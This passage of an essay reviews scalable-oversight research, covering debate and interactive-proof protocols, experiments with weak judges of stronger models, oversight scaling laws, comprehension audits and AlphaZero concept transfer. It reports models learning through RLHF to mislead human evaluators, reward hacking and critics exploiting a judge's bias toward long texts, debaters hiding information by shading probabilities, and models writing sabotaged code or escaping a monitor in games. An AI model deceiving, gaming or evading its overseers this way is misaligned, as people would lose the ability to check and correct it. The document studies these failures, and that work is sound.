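The judge would do better not to depend on at least one AI system being truthful, in case none is. Chen and colleagues therefore went back to a single prover. They knew from work by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that this could not work for every computation with an oracle. Intuitively, if the result depends on every one of a million human judgements, a liar needs to falsify only one, so the verifier would have to check them all.

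They assume instead that the computation is robust, so that changing a small share of the judgements does not change the result. To prove a false result, the prover then has to falsify more than that share. If the share is 10 per cent, checking 44 judgements at random will catch a false one more than 99 per cent of the time. If it is 1 per cent, the verifier has to check 459 for the same assurance. The prover also has to show that it asked the right questions and combined the answers properly. They also give a protocol for oracles that are simple polynomials, for which the question "What if *x* is 7?" makes sense.

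Chen and colleagues defend robustness by pointing out that people make mistakes, so a result that one mistaken judgement could overturn would not mean much. That is reasonable for a majority vote, but one of their own examples is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so a single bad clause would change the verdict. A bridge may be similar, since one weak joint can bring it down. Asking several engineers about each joint would protect the result against stray errors, but somebody would still have to examine every joint.

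*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to question an AI system that is impossible with a human witness. The questioners save a copy of the system's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question. The system doesn't remember the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit. Suppose the superior mind has fixed its estimates of the load on a thousand parts of the bridge. The engineers ask for number 212, restore the saved state and ask for number 640. They can treat the answers as if they came from a text that the system wrote beforehand, which is what a probabilistically checkable proof requires.

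For robust computations, a cheating prover has at most a one-in-three chance of passing a single run, even with unlimited computing power. Its chance of passing all seven of seven runs is less than one in 2,000. The verifier needs to study the computation once beforehand. After that, its work depends mainly on the length of the question and answer and on how robust the computation is, and hardly at all on how long the computation is. The protocol uses no cryptography and no second prover. But the guarantee fails if the system can store anything outside the part that the verifier rewinds, such as a note in a file or on a website, because it could then keep a record of the earlier questions.

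Guan and colleagues tried the protocol with a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right only 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation was a majority vote over up to 67 million such guesses. At the largest size, the verifier checked a median of about 80 guesses and took about an eighth as long as a direct count, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the vote just as well by sampling some guesses without a prover. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that the work it requires grows as the theory predicts, but it provides little evidence about harder questions.

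### When the checker makes mistakes

In most of these theorems the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every step correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces it with a person who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes. One AI system defends a fixed claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

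Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit, whatever the system answers. Their theorem assumes that the claim is definitely true or false. It also requires someone to supply limits, which the protocol does not produce, on how often a check will pass a false claim and how often the person will carry out the check wrongly.

Their example is a conference organiser who checks a schedule for clashes. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, checking one at random will expose a bad schedule at least one time in 20. But she would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent, which is about three times the work of checking all 20 requirements. Random checks save work only when each has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

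In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds invented a quick way to check the product of two square tables of numbers. If each table is 100 by 100, working out the product in the usual way takes a million multiplications. Freivalds's check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes about 10,000. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so five checks, each with a new random list, reduce the risk of accepting one to about 3 per cent with a twentieth of the multiplications.

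More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the system answers adequately 99 per cent of the time and the person carries out a check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a true claim survives five checks about 86 per cent of the time and twenty checks about 55 per cent of the time. A tired engineer who keeps asking questions may reject a sound warning. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which several small checks are more reliable than one big one, but their simulations involved no people, so they could not measure how reliably people carry out the checks.

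### Learning to debate honestly

Proving that an honest debater *can* win does not show that training will produce one. In most of the theory, the debaters already know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues instead assume that the debaters must learn this from the judge's verdicts.

The usual goal of winning goes wrong in a very small example. In each round, one debater answers the same yes-or-no question and supports the answer with one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the correct verdict whatever the opponent says, while the weak one lets the opponent decide the verdict. If the first debater begins with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and the opponent always gives in, the first debater wins every round and never has a reason to change. The first debater begins this way a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all the answers will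 be wrong. If the opponent always objects, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

An opponent might give in because success is usually measured by the worst case, in which the first debater has an unbeatable argument every time. All strategies then lose equally often, so an energetic opponent scores the same as a lazy one. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses the opponent could have avoided. They also construct a case in which opponents who follow this better rule are wrong half the time in the worst case, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

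Their results about a fallible judge are more worrying. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, they will in some cases make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels lead to only about *k* extra mistakes, plus some smaller terms. These theorems assume that the debaters know which family of judges their judge belongs to, and the bad cases are artificial. Even so, the theorems make it unsafe to assume that a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time will train debaters who are wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

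### True evidence that misleads

A debater can also win honestly and still steer the judge toward other conclusions, because there are usually many true arguments for a correct verdict to choose from. In a debate about the bridge, a superior mind might cite only the defects left by one contractor, even though others also prove the bridge unsafe. The engineers would be right to close the bridge, but they might also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the contractor was dishonest, which nobody had asked about.

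Holland and colleagues study a simple form of this in the debate where the first debater states probabilities. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so the debater can shade each probability slightly up or down without losing. Someone who reads the whole debate can then learn something about a hidden matter from the pattern of shading. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and doubling the shading roughly quadruples it. They propose an extra check for probabilities that are shaded in the same direction round after round, which limits this particular trick but gives the judge more work.

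The mathematics measures how much the record of the debate reveals, not whether a reader believes anything false. But it does show that a guarantee of a correct verdict leaves the debater some freedom. The engineers could reduce that freedom a little by asking for all the serious defects, not just enough to settle the question.

### What the engineers would need

To use any of these protocols, the engineers would first have to make "the bridge will fail within a year" exact by specifying how much traffic the bridge will carry, how cold the winter will be and what counts as failure. The superior mind could then prove what follows from a model of the bridge, but as with a formal proof, somebody would have to check that the model matched the real bridge.

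The superior mind would also have to answer the questions. If it could see at a glance that the bridge would fail but could not lay out its reasoning, it might pass a blind test on steel bars. But it could not complete a sum-check or defend its judgement step by step in a long debate, and the engineers would reject its warning even if it were true. So they have strong reason to believe a claim that passes a good protocol, but much less reason to think a claim is false because it fails.

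Human judgement also fits the mathematical assumptions poorly. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function whose answer to a question never depends on earlier questions. The version for uncertain answers allows the answer to vary, but only randomly and independently of earlier questions and answers. An engineer who has just seen photographs of a collapsed bridge may judge the next crack more severely, and if asked about the same crack twice, she will probably remember her first answer. A debater could exploit this by choosing the order of the questions.

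Zhang and colleagues point out that the formal theories of debate define the correct answer by human judgements. If all the city's engineers underestimate the danger of a certain kind of crack, these protocols will reliably give the answer that follows from their mistake. A superior mind that correctly argued that the crack was more dangerous would lose the debate.

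## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger AI systems

The theorems about debate establish what a judge can achieve under stated assumptions. Since 2022, researchers have also run experiments to test how well people and weaker AI systems judge stronger AI systems in practice. The results are relevant to a disagreement among AI safety researchers about how hard it is for judges to assess work they could not have done themselves.

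### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who has led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent AI debate, believe that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Most people could not design a phone but can tell within a week of buying one whether it is good. If the same is true of AI systems' work, people can delegate tasks they could not do themselves and keep only the results that pass their checks.

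Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, thinks this fails when the checker lacks the relevant knowledge. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people who do not know how pressure and temperature are related. The machine works in four stages:

1. A compressor squeezes a gas, which makes it hot.
2. The hot gas runs through pipes outdoors, loses heat to the outside air and turns into a liquid.
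3. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, where its pressure drops and it becomes very cold.
4. The cold fluid runs through pipes indoors, takes in heat from the room and returns to the compressor.

These people could confirm that the pipes join up and that the motor turns. But they would not know why the air should come out cold, because the drawings do not contain the law of physics that explains it.

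They could build the machine and put a hand in front of it to check that it cools, but this test would not reveal its other effects. From the 1930s, many refrigerators and air conditioners used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, and scientists did not realise until the 1970s that these could damage the ozone layer. Yudkowsky also argues that people might not survive a failed trial of the most powerful AI systems.

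John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has argued with Christiano about a different air conditioner, a portable one with a single hose. It carries heat away by blowing room air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who stands in front of it feels a cool breeze and may never notice the problem. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth writes that he can't easily see a product's flaws when he doesn't know what to look for. He thinks this is normal for most goods, whereas he understands Christiano to think it is rare. He expects the same ignorance to undermine attempts to delegate AI safety research to AI systems.

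Christiano's side replies that it claimed only that judging is easier than producing, not that judging is easy. A refrigerator may have flaws that its owner will never find, but the owner would do far worse trying to build a better one. A checker can also refuse whatever is too hard to judge, which helps even when producing is easier than judging. Anyone can write a program that stops, but Turing's work in 1936 implies that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Someone who needs a program that stops can still reject an obscure one and ask for one that plainly stops.

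Wentworth's side can answer that some of what people care about is usually hard to check. An AI system that has to win their approval will provide what they check and may neglect the rest.

Both sides could be right about the bridge. If the engineers need five years to design a bridge and two years to find the flaw in someone else's design, judging is easier than producing, but two years is too long if the bridge will fail within one. Leike's best reply is that AI systems can help people look for flaws. Researchers can test whether such help works when the AI systems may be wrong or dishonest.

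### How to make a gap

Experimenters have to know the right answer to score a judge, so they use questions that somebody can already answer. They create the gap between the judge and the system it assesses artificially, either by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker AI model as the judge.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic described an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The researchers chose tasks on which an AI model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people tried to answer with the model's help, and the researchers used the experts' answers only to mark the results. One task was a set of exam questions on many subjects, and the other was a set of questions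 about long texts that participants had only a few minutes to read.

People who discussed the questions with the model did substantially better than both the model alone and people without help, even though the model was often wrong. So a person can sometimes take what is useful from an unreliable adviser and reject the rest. However, the model's mistakes in this experiment were not attempts to mislead.

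### Two debaters or one adviser

Later experiments made some advisers argue for wrong answers. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people with hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judges had not read the story. Two people who had read it argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after these debates, compared with 74 per cent when they had a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer in half the cases.

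In the debates, 46 per cent of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, and such mistakes should become rarer as debaters improve. With a single adviser, 52 per cent of errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which should happen more often as advisers improve.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate the answers to questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Weaker AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time with a debate and 48 per cent without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because a superior mind would presumably be very persuasive.

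But these judges lacked only access to a text they could have understood. Once a debater quotes the sentence that settles the question, any reader can see that it does. This is like showing the engineers a maintenance record they hadn't found. The people in Yudkowsky's example already have all the drawings, so quoting from the drawings wouldn't help them.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on questions in mathematics, programming, logic and image interpretation, as well as questions about texts hidden from the judges. Judges did better after reading a debate than after hearing from a single adviser assigned a side at random. But when nothing was hidden from them, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question themselves.

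### When the judge can see everything

A single adviser who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a poor stand-in for an honest expert. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made a fairer comparison. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its answer. In some trials, a critic also said whether it agreed. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was right. The experimenters could check the answer automatically, by running the program or comparing the puzzle answer with the solution.

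They tried five pairs of strong and weak models. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

Elasky and colleagues found that a pair succeeded only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge tended to report the critic's disagreement as one more opinion. If a second AI system says that joint 40 is overloaded, for example, the engineers learn much more by measuring the joint than by noting that the two systems disagree. However, five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful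 pairs were also the most capable ones.

One of their results supports Leike and Christiano. In one successful pair, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles alone, while the model it judged could solve 62.5 per cent. The judge still got better at recognising wrong answers when somebody pointed out the flaw. A single critique gave almost all of this benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt.

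Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used people as judges in the main experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read what Claude Opus 4.5 said about them, and chose again.

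The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among those who read a debate, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a single adviser. This is good evidence that debate moved people in the right direction, but weaker evidence that it left them well informed. The percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 53 ended up right, and 92 coin tosses would produce at least 53 heads about 9 per cent of the time. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started with a lower share of right answers.

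More confident participants were right more often. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Group votes that gave more weight to confident members were right 46 per cent of the time before the debate and 65 per cent after it.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though this might be due to chance, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies something the judge lacks. Large models probably knew the facts already, and the smallest may have been too weak to follow the arguments.

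They also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5 per cent of the time against 8.6). In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8 per cent against 11.1).

Agreement between advisers can cause the same trouble. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies two advisers who try to settle their differences before a judge decides. Its theory assumes that the judge will almost always accept an answer they agree on, as most people probably would. But if both advisers have the same blind spot, they won't disagree about the mistake it causes, and the judge will accept it.

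### Training a strong model on weak judgements

AI companies use judgements to train models as well as to check single answers, so a judge's mistakes can affect everything a model later does. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much damage such mistakes do in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023):

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
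2. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.
4. They measured how much of the gap between the small model and the well-trained large one the large model had closed in step 2.

If the small model scores 60, the well-trained large model scores 90, and the large model with the weak teacher scores 75, the last has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

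The large models usually outperformed their teachers. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4, and the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was probably because GPT-4 already had most of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only had to show it which task to do. But in predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, simple training on weak labels closed only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the large model trained on correct labels.

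Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up might be too easy. GPT-4 had been trained on much human writing about tasks like these, whereas a superior mind may have to do things that no human has written about. Human mistakes, such as a misjudgement that all the city's engineers share, may also be easier to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

Training can also teach a model to exploit its judges. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of. People in the study had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. They accepted wrong answers more often after the model had gone through RLHF, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for computer programs. The model became more convincing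 without being asked to deceive anyone, but it got no better at the tasks.

The short time limit probably made the evaluators easier to fool. But an engineer with a week to assess a superior mind's thousand-page report may be similarly short of time. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI explanations made people work faster but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

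*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on whether adding a critic could stop a model from learning to mislead a weaker judge. The model was trained to solve mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. Without a critic, the reward kept rising but the answers eventually got worse, because the solver was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge then remained reliable for much longer.

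The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its best level as training went on, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

The critic also exploited the judge's bias towards long texts. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words fixed this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws. The researchers think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. They mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Without an answer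 key, a critic that misled the judge about one bridge in fifty would be much harder to notice than one that won every time.

### As the gap widens

Most of these experiments compare a few models at fixed distances. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the distance grows. They had many models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

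- in Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them;
- in Debate, a judge tries to pick the right side;
- in Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for hidden sabotage in a program; and
- in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a fictional AI system from escaping.

They rated players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated *D* points below an opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) probability of winning. At 400 points that is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Each model had a general rating, based on how users of a public website compared its answers with other models', and separate ratings in each game for overseeing and for evading oversight.

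The results differed greatly between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the saboteurs more than the inspectors, mostly because stronger models wrote sabotage that worked more often. Their working sabotage was no harder to detect than that of weaker models. The size of the capability gap that people can oversee therefore depends on the task.

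They then considered a ladder, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the task favours inspectors, giving an overseer an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and people want to oversee a system 1,200 points above the model they trust. If the trusted model oversees that system directly, it is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. With three steps of 400 points, each overseer is effectively 400 points ahead, and the whole ladder succeeds about 75 per cent of the time. Six steps raise this to 83 per cent, but twelve lower it to 81 per cent because more steps can fail.

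If overseers have no such advantage, the ladder lowers the chance of success. Two jumps of 200 points succeed about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a single jump of 400.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance that oversight would succeed in each of their four games when the system was 400 points above the first overseer and the best number of steps was used. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. A judge who tossed a coin in Debate would be right half the time, so the figure for that game is only slightly better than chance.

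These estimates depend on straight lines fitted to imperfect ratings of older models, and the models were only playing assigned roles. The ladder also depends on every system that passes inspection being trustworthy. If one system passes by deceiving its overseer, the checks on all the systems above it depend on a dishonest judge.

### From an artificial gap to a real one

Experiments that create an artificial gap between the judge and the AI are a good test of how a procedure works while the judge can still understand the evidence. They have found conditions for success, such as a critic that knows more than the judge and a judge who checks what the critic says. The engineers could use both conditions to plan their inquiry into the bridge.

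The experiments are much less like Yudkowsky's air conditioner. The judges who had not read a story knew what stories were. Carro's participants knew little about mirror life, but they only had to choose between two plain statements. Carro and her colleagues note that the task involved no long chain of reasoning, and they wrote the statements themselves without having specialists verify them. An experiment could get closer to Yudkowsky's case by asking people who have never studied physics to choose between two designs for a machine, only one of which would work. But the debaters could still teach those judges physics that people already know how to teach. No experiment with an answer key can reproduce a case in which a superior mind uses a concept that no human has yet learned, because someone has to understand the matter well enough to write the key.

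The advisers' dishonesty in these experiments is also artificial, because researchers usually tell them to defend a wrong answer. Such an adviser has no plans beyond the experiment, so it has no reason to give honest answers for years so that people will trust a single lie.

We may therefore learn more about superior minds from failures in these experiments than from successes. If people accept wrong answers from today's models on questions with known answers, they are likely to do so with more capable models on harder questions. But this inference has limits, because a paid participant with ten minutes has less time, training and reason to be careful than an engineer who would be held responsible if a bridge collapsed.

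### More than anyone can read

People may also fail to check work they could easily understand, simply because there is too much of it. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives a simple model of this for computer programs, in which AI systems change a program at some rate and people can read only a fixed number of the changes. Suppose that people can read 100 changes a day, 5 per cent of changes contain a mistake, and a reader notices four out of five mistakes.

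| Changes a day | With mistakes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4 | 496 |

A better AI system would make fewer mistakes per change, but it may also make more changes. To keep missed mistakes at one a day when changes rise from 100 to 1,000, the share of changes with mistakes would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. Gholinejad is mainly concerned with mistakes that ability alone won't prevent, such as relying on an instruction that the project's owners have since changed. His paper also presents his own tool for the problem, and the model is an argument rather than a measurement. People could do better than the table suggests if they could tell which changes were risky and read those first.

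Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public software projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183 per cent, while the number of comments that human reviewers made per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of its earlier level, and to 36 per cent where there were signs that AI had written the code. These figures are consistent with reviewers writing about as many comments as before, but spreading them over far more code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since clean code may need fewer. The AI companies' private projects may also differ from the public ones studied.

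Splitting the reading among more people helps only if their separate judgements can be combined into a reliable verdict. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the bad arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people understand the AI research they are responsible for, rather than trying to read all of it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for something like an oral examination. Those people may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the design,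 code and process, at least one of them must be able to explain what they did and why. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can yet do that fully.

If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team understands it. The company may not punish individuals, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to cram or cheat. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

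The number of audits needed depends on what the auditors want to find. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditors who check 17 at random have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99). If only one project in twenty would fail, they need 90 audits for the same chance. So auditors could discover with relatively few audits that a company no longer understands much of its own work, but they would probably miss a single dangerous project unless something else drew attention to it.

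Nobody had tried the idea at an AI company when Bodkin and colleagues proposed it. They admit that auditors who depend on a company for access or income may be reluctant to fail it, and that companies in a race may weaken the rules. People can also sincerely explain something false. Wen's experiments suggest that a model trained to win approval can make wrong work look right, and such a model might mislead the team that has to explain the work. The auditors would have some protection because they study the work themselves, but the same account could mislead them too.

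A rule that work must wait until people understand it suits a plan to build something, because waiting is usually safe. If the superior mind proposed a repair to the bridge, the engineers could reasonably refuse to start until one of them could explain how the new steel would carry the load. The same rule would be dangerous if applied to a warning that the bridge was going to fail, because the bridge might fall while the engineers kept it open and tried to work out why.

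## What AI systems do at a glance and what they must write out

Locke thought that angels see truths at a glance while people reason in slow steps, but many AI systems do both. Researchers can stop a system from writing out steps and measure how well it does without them. The result matters to the engineers at the bridge, because they have an argument to read only if the superior mind needed to write one out to reach its verdict.

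### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later. The AlphaGo team put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, in a post that History of Information quotes.

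That figure describes what people do, not whether the move was good. Most moves that experts would almost never play are bad, so the commentators had good reason to doubt this one. AlphaGo chose it after trying out possible continuations, because it led to positions that looked better than those after more ordinary moves.

AlphaGo's win in that game is weak evidence that the move was good, since it also won three of the other four games. Players became convinced by studying the move. Humans can also play moves that astonish experts. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his own move 78, which Google DeepMind gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000.

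### Evaluating a position and searching ahead

AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess, combine a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network does a fixed amount of calculation to estimate who is winning and which moves look promising. The search then tries out moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises the first estimate based on the results.

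Suppose a chess network gives White a 70 per cent chance of winning after capturing a pawn, and 60 per cent after a quiet king move. A search then looks at Black's replies. Black's best reply leaves White with a 25 per cent chance after the capture and 58 per cent after the king move, so White should move the king. Looking one move further showed that the first estimate for the capture was far too high.

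A search of this kind resembles demonstration as Locke describes it, in which each step is grasped at a glance. But the network's judgements at a glance are often mistaken, whereas Locke held that each step of a demonstration leaves no room for doubt.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a program could play chess using estimates alone. They had Stockfish 16, a very strong program that searches, assess every legal move in every position from ten million games between people, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken one computer 24 years. They then trained a network to predict these estimates. The network rates each legal move once and plays the one with the highest rating.

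In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this from memory, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The next table compares it with other programs. The ratings in the table come from a tournament among the programs, so they can't be compared with the 2895 rating against people.

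| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Search still makes a large difference. A gap of 478 Elo points means that AlphaZero with search would score about 94 per cent of the available points against AlphaZero without it.

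The network also has an odd weakness in positions that it is winning easily. In one game it could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Both count as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so nothing in its scoring favoured the quicker way. It has no record of its previous move either, so it may switch from one winning plan to another, and every extra move is another chance to blunder. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. A superior mind might likewise be right that the engineers can save the bridge, yet have no settled plan for saving it.

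But judging at a glance can also work where searching step by step does badly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, includes a position with a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that an opponent with more pieces cannot break through. Searching ahead is a poor way to recognise a fortress, because however far a program looks, the attacker still has more pieces and has not yet broken through. The team's network judged the position to be a draw and found the only move that draws.

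It is less clear that these networks know at a glance, because their judgements may only look immediate from outside. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 16 layers, each working on the results of the layer below. In a test with smaller networks, versions with two or four layers solved about half the puzzles, versions with 16 solved about four-fifths, and versions with 32 did no better. The researchers suggest that the layers may carry out something like a short search. The network also learned everything it can do from a program that searches. Descartes thought that a person could go over a chain of reasoning until it felt like a single act, and training seems to have done something similar here.

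### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had found

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still detect many human chess concepts in its internal activity. This fits Leibniz's view that higher minds share our foundations and still have to reason.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lacked, so they started from the machine. Their method had four stages:

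1. They looked through AlphaZero's searches for positions where it clearly preferred one line of play to another.
2. For each, they looked for a pattern of internal activity that was stronger at every step of the preferred line than in the rejected one. They used as few of the network's internal numbers as possible, to keep the pattern simple.
3. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then do better on new examples.
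4. They kept it only if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than it fitted games between human grandmasters.

The third stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a thousand candidates, about 17 would remain after both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers had no names for them.

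| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. In one puzzle a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players know each of these ideas separately, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way, where human principles advise against it.

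This suggests that people can learn some of a superior mind's concepts from examples when nobody can put them into words, which is encouraging for anyone trying to check its judgements. The grandmasters seem to have learned them by being shown, as Locke thought people learn colours.

The evidence is thin, though. The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, got worse on two and stayed level on three. By chance alone, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it looks. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers admit that the lesson may just have prompted the players to look for strange moves.

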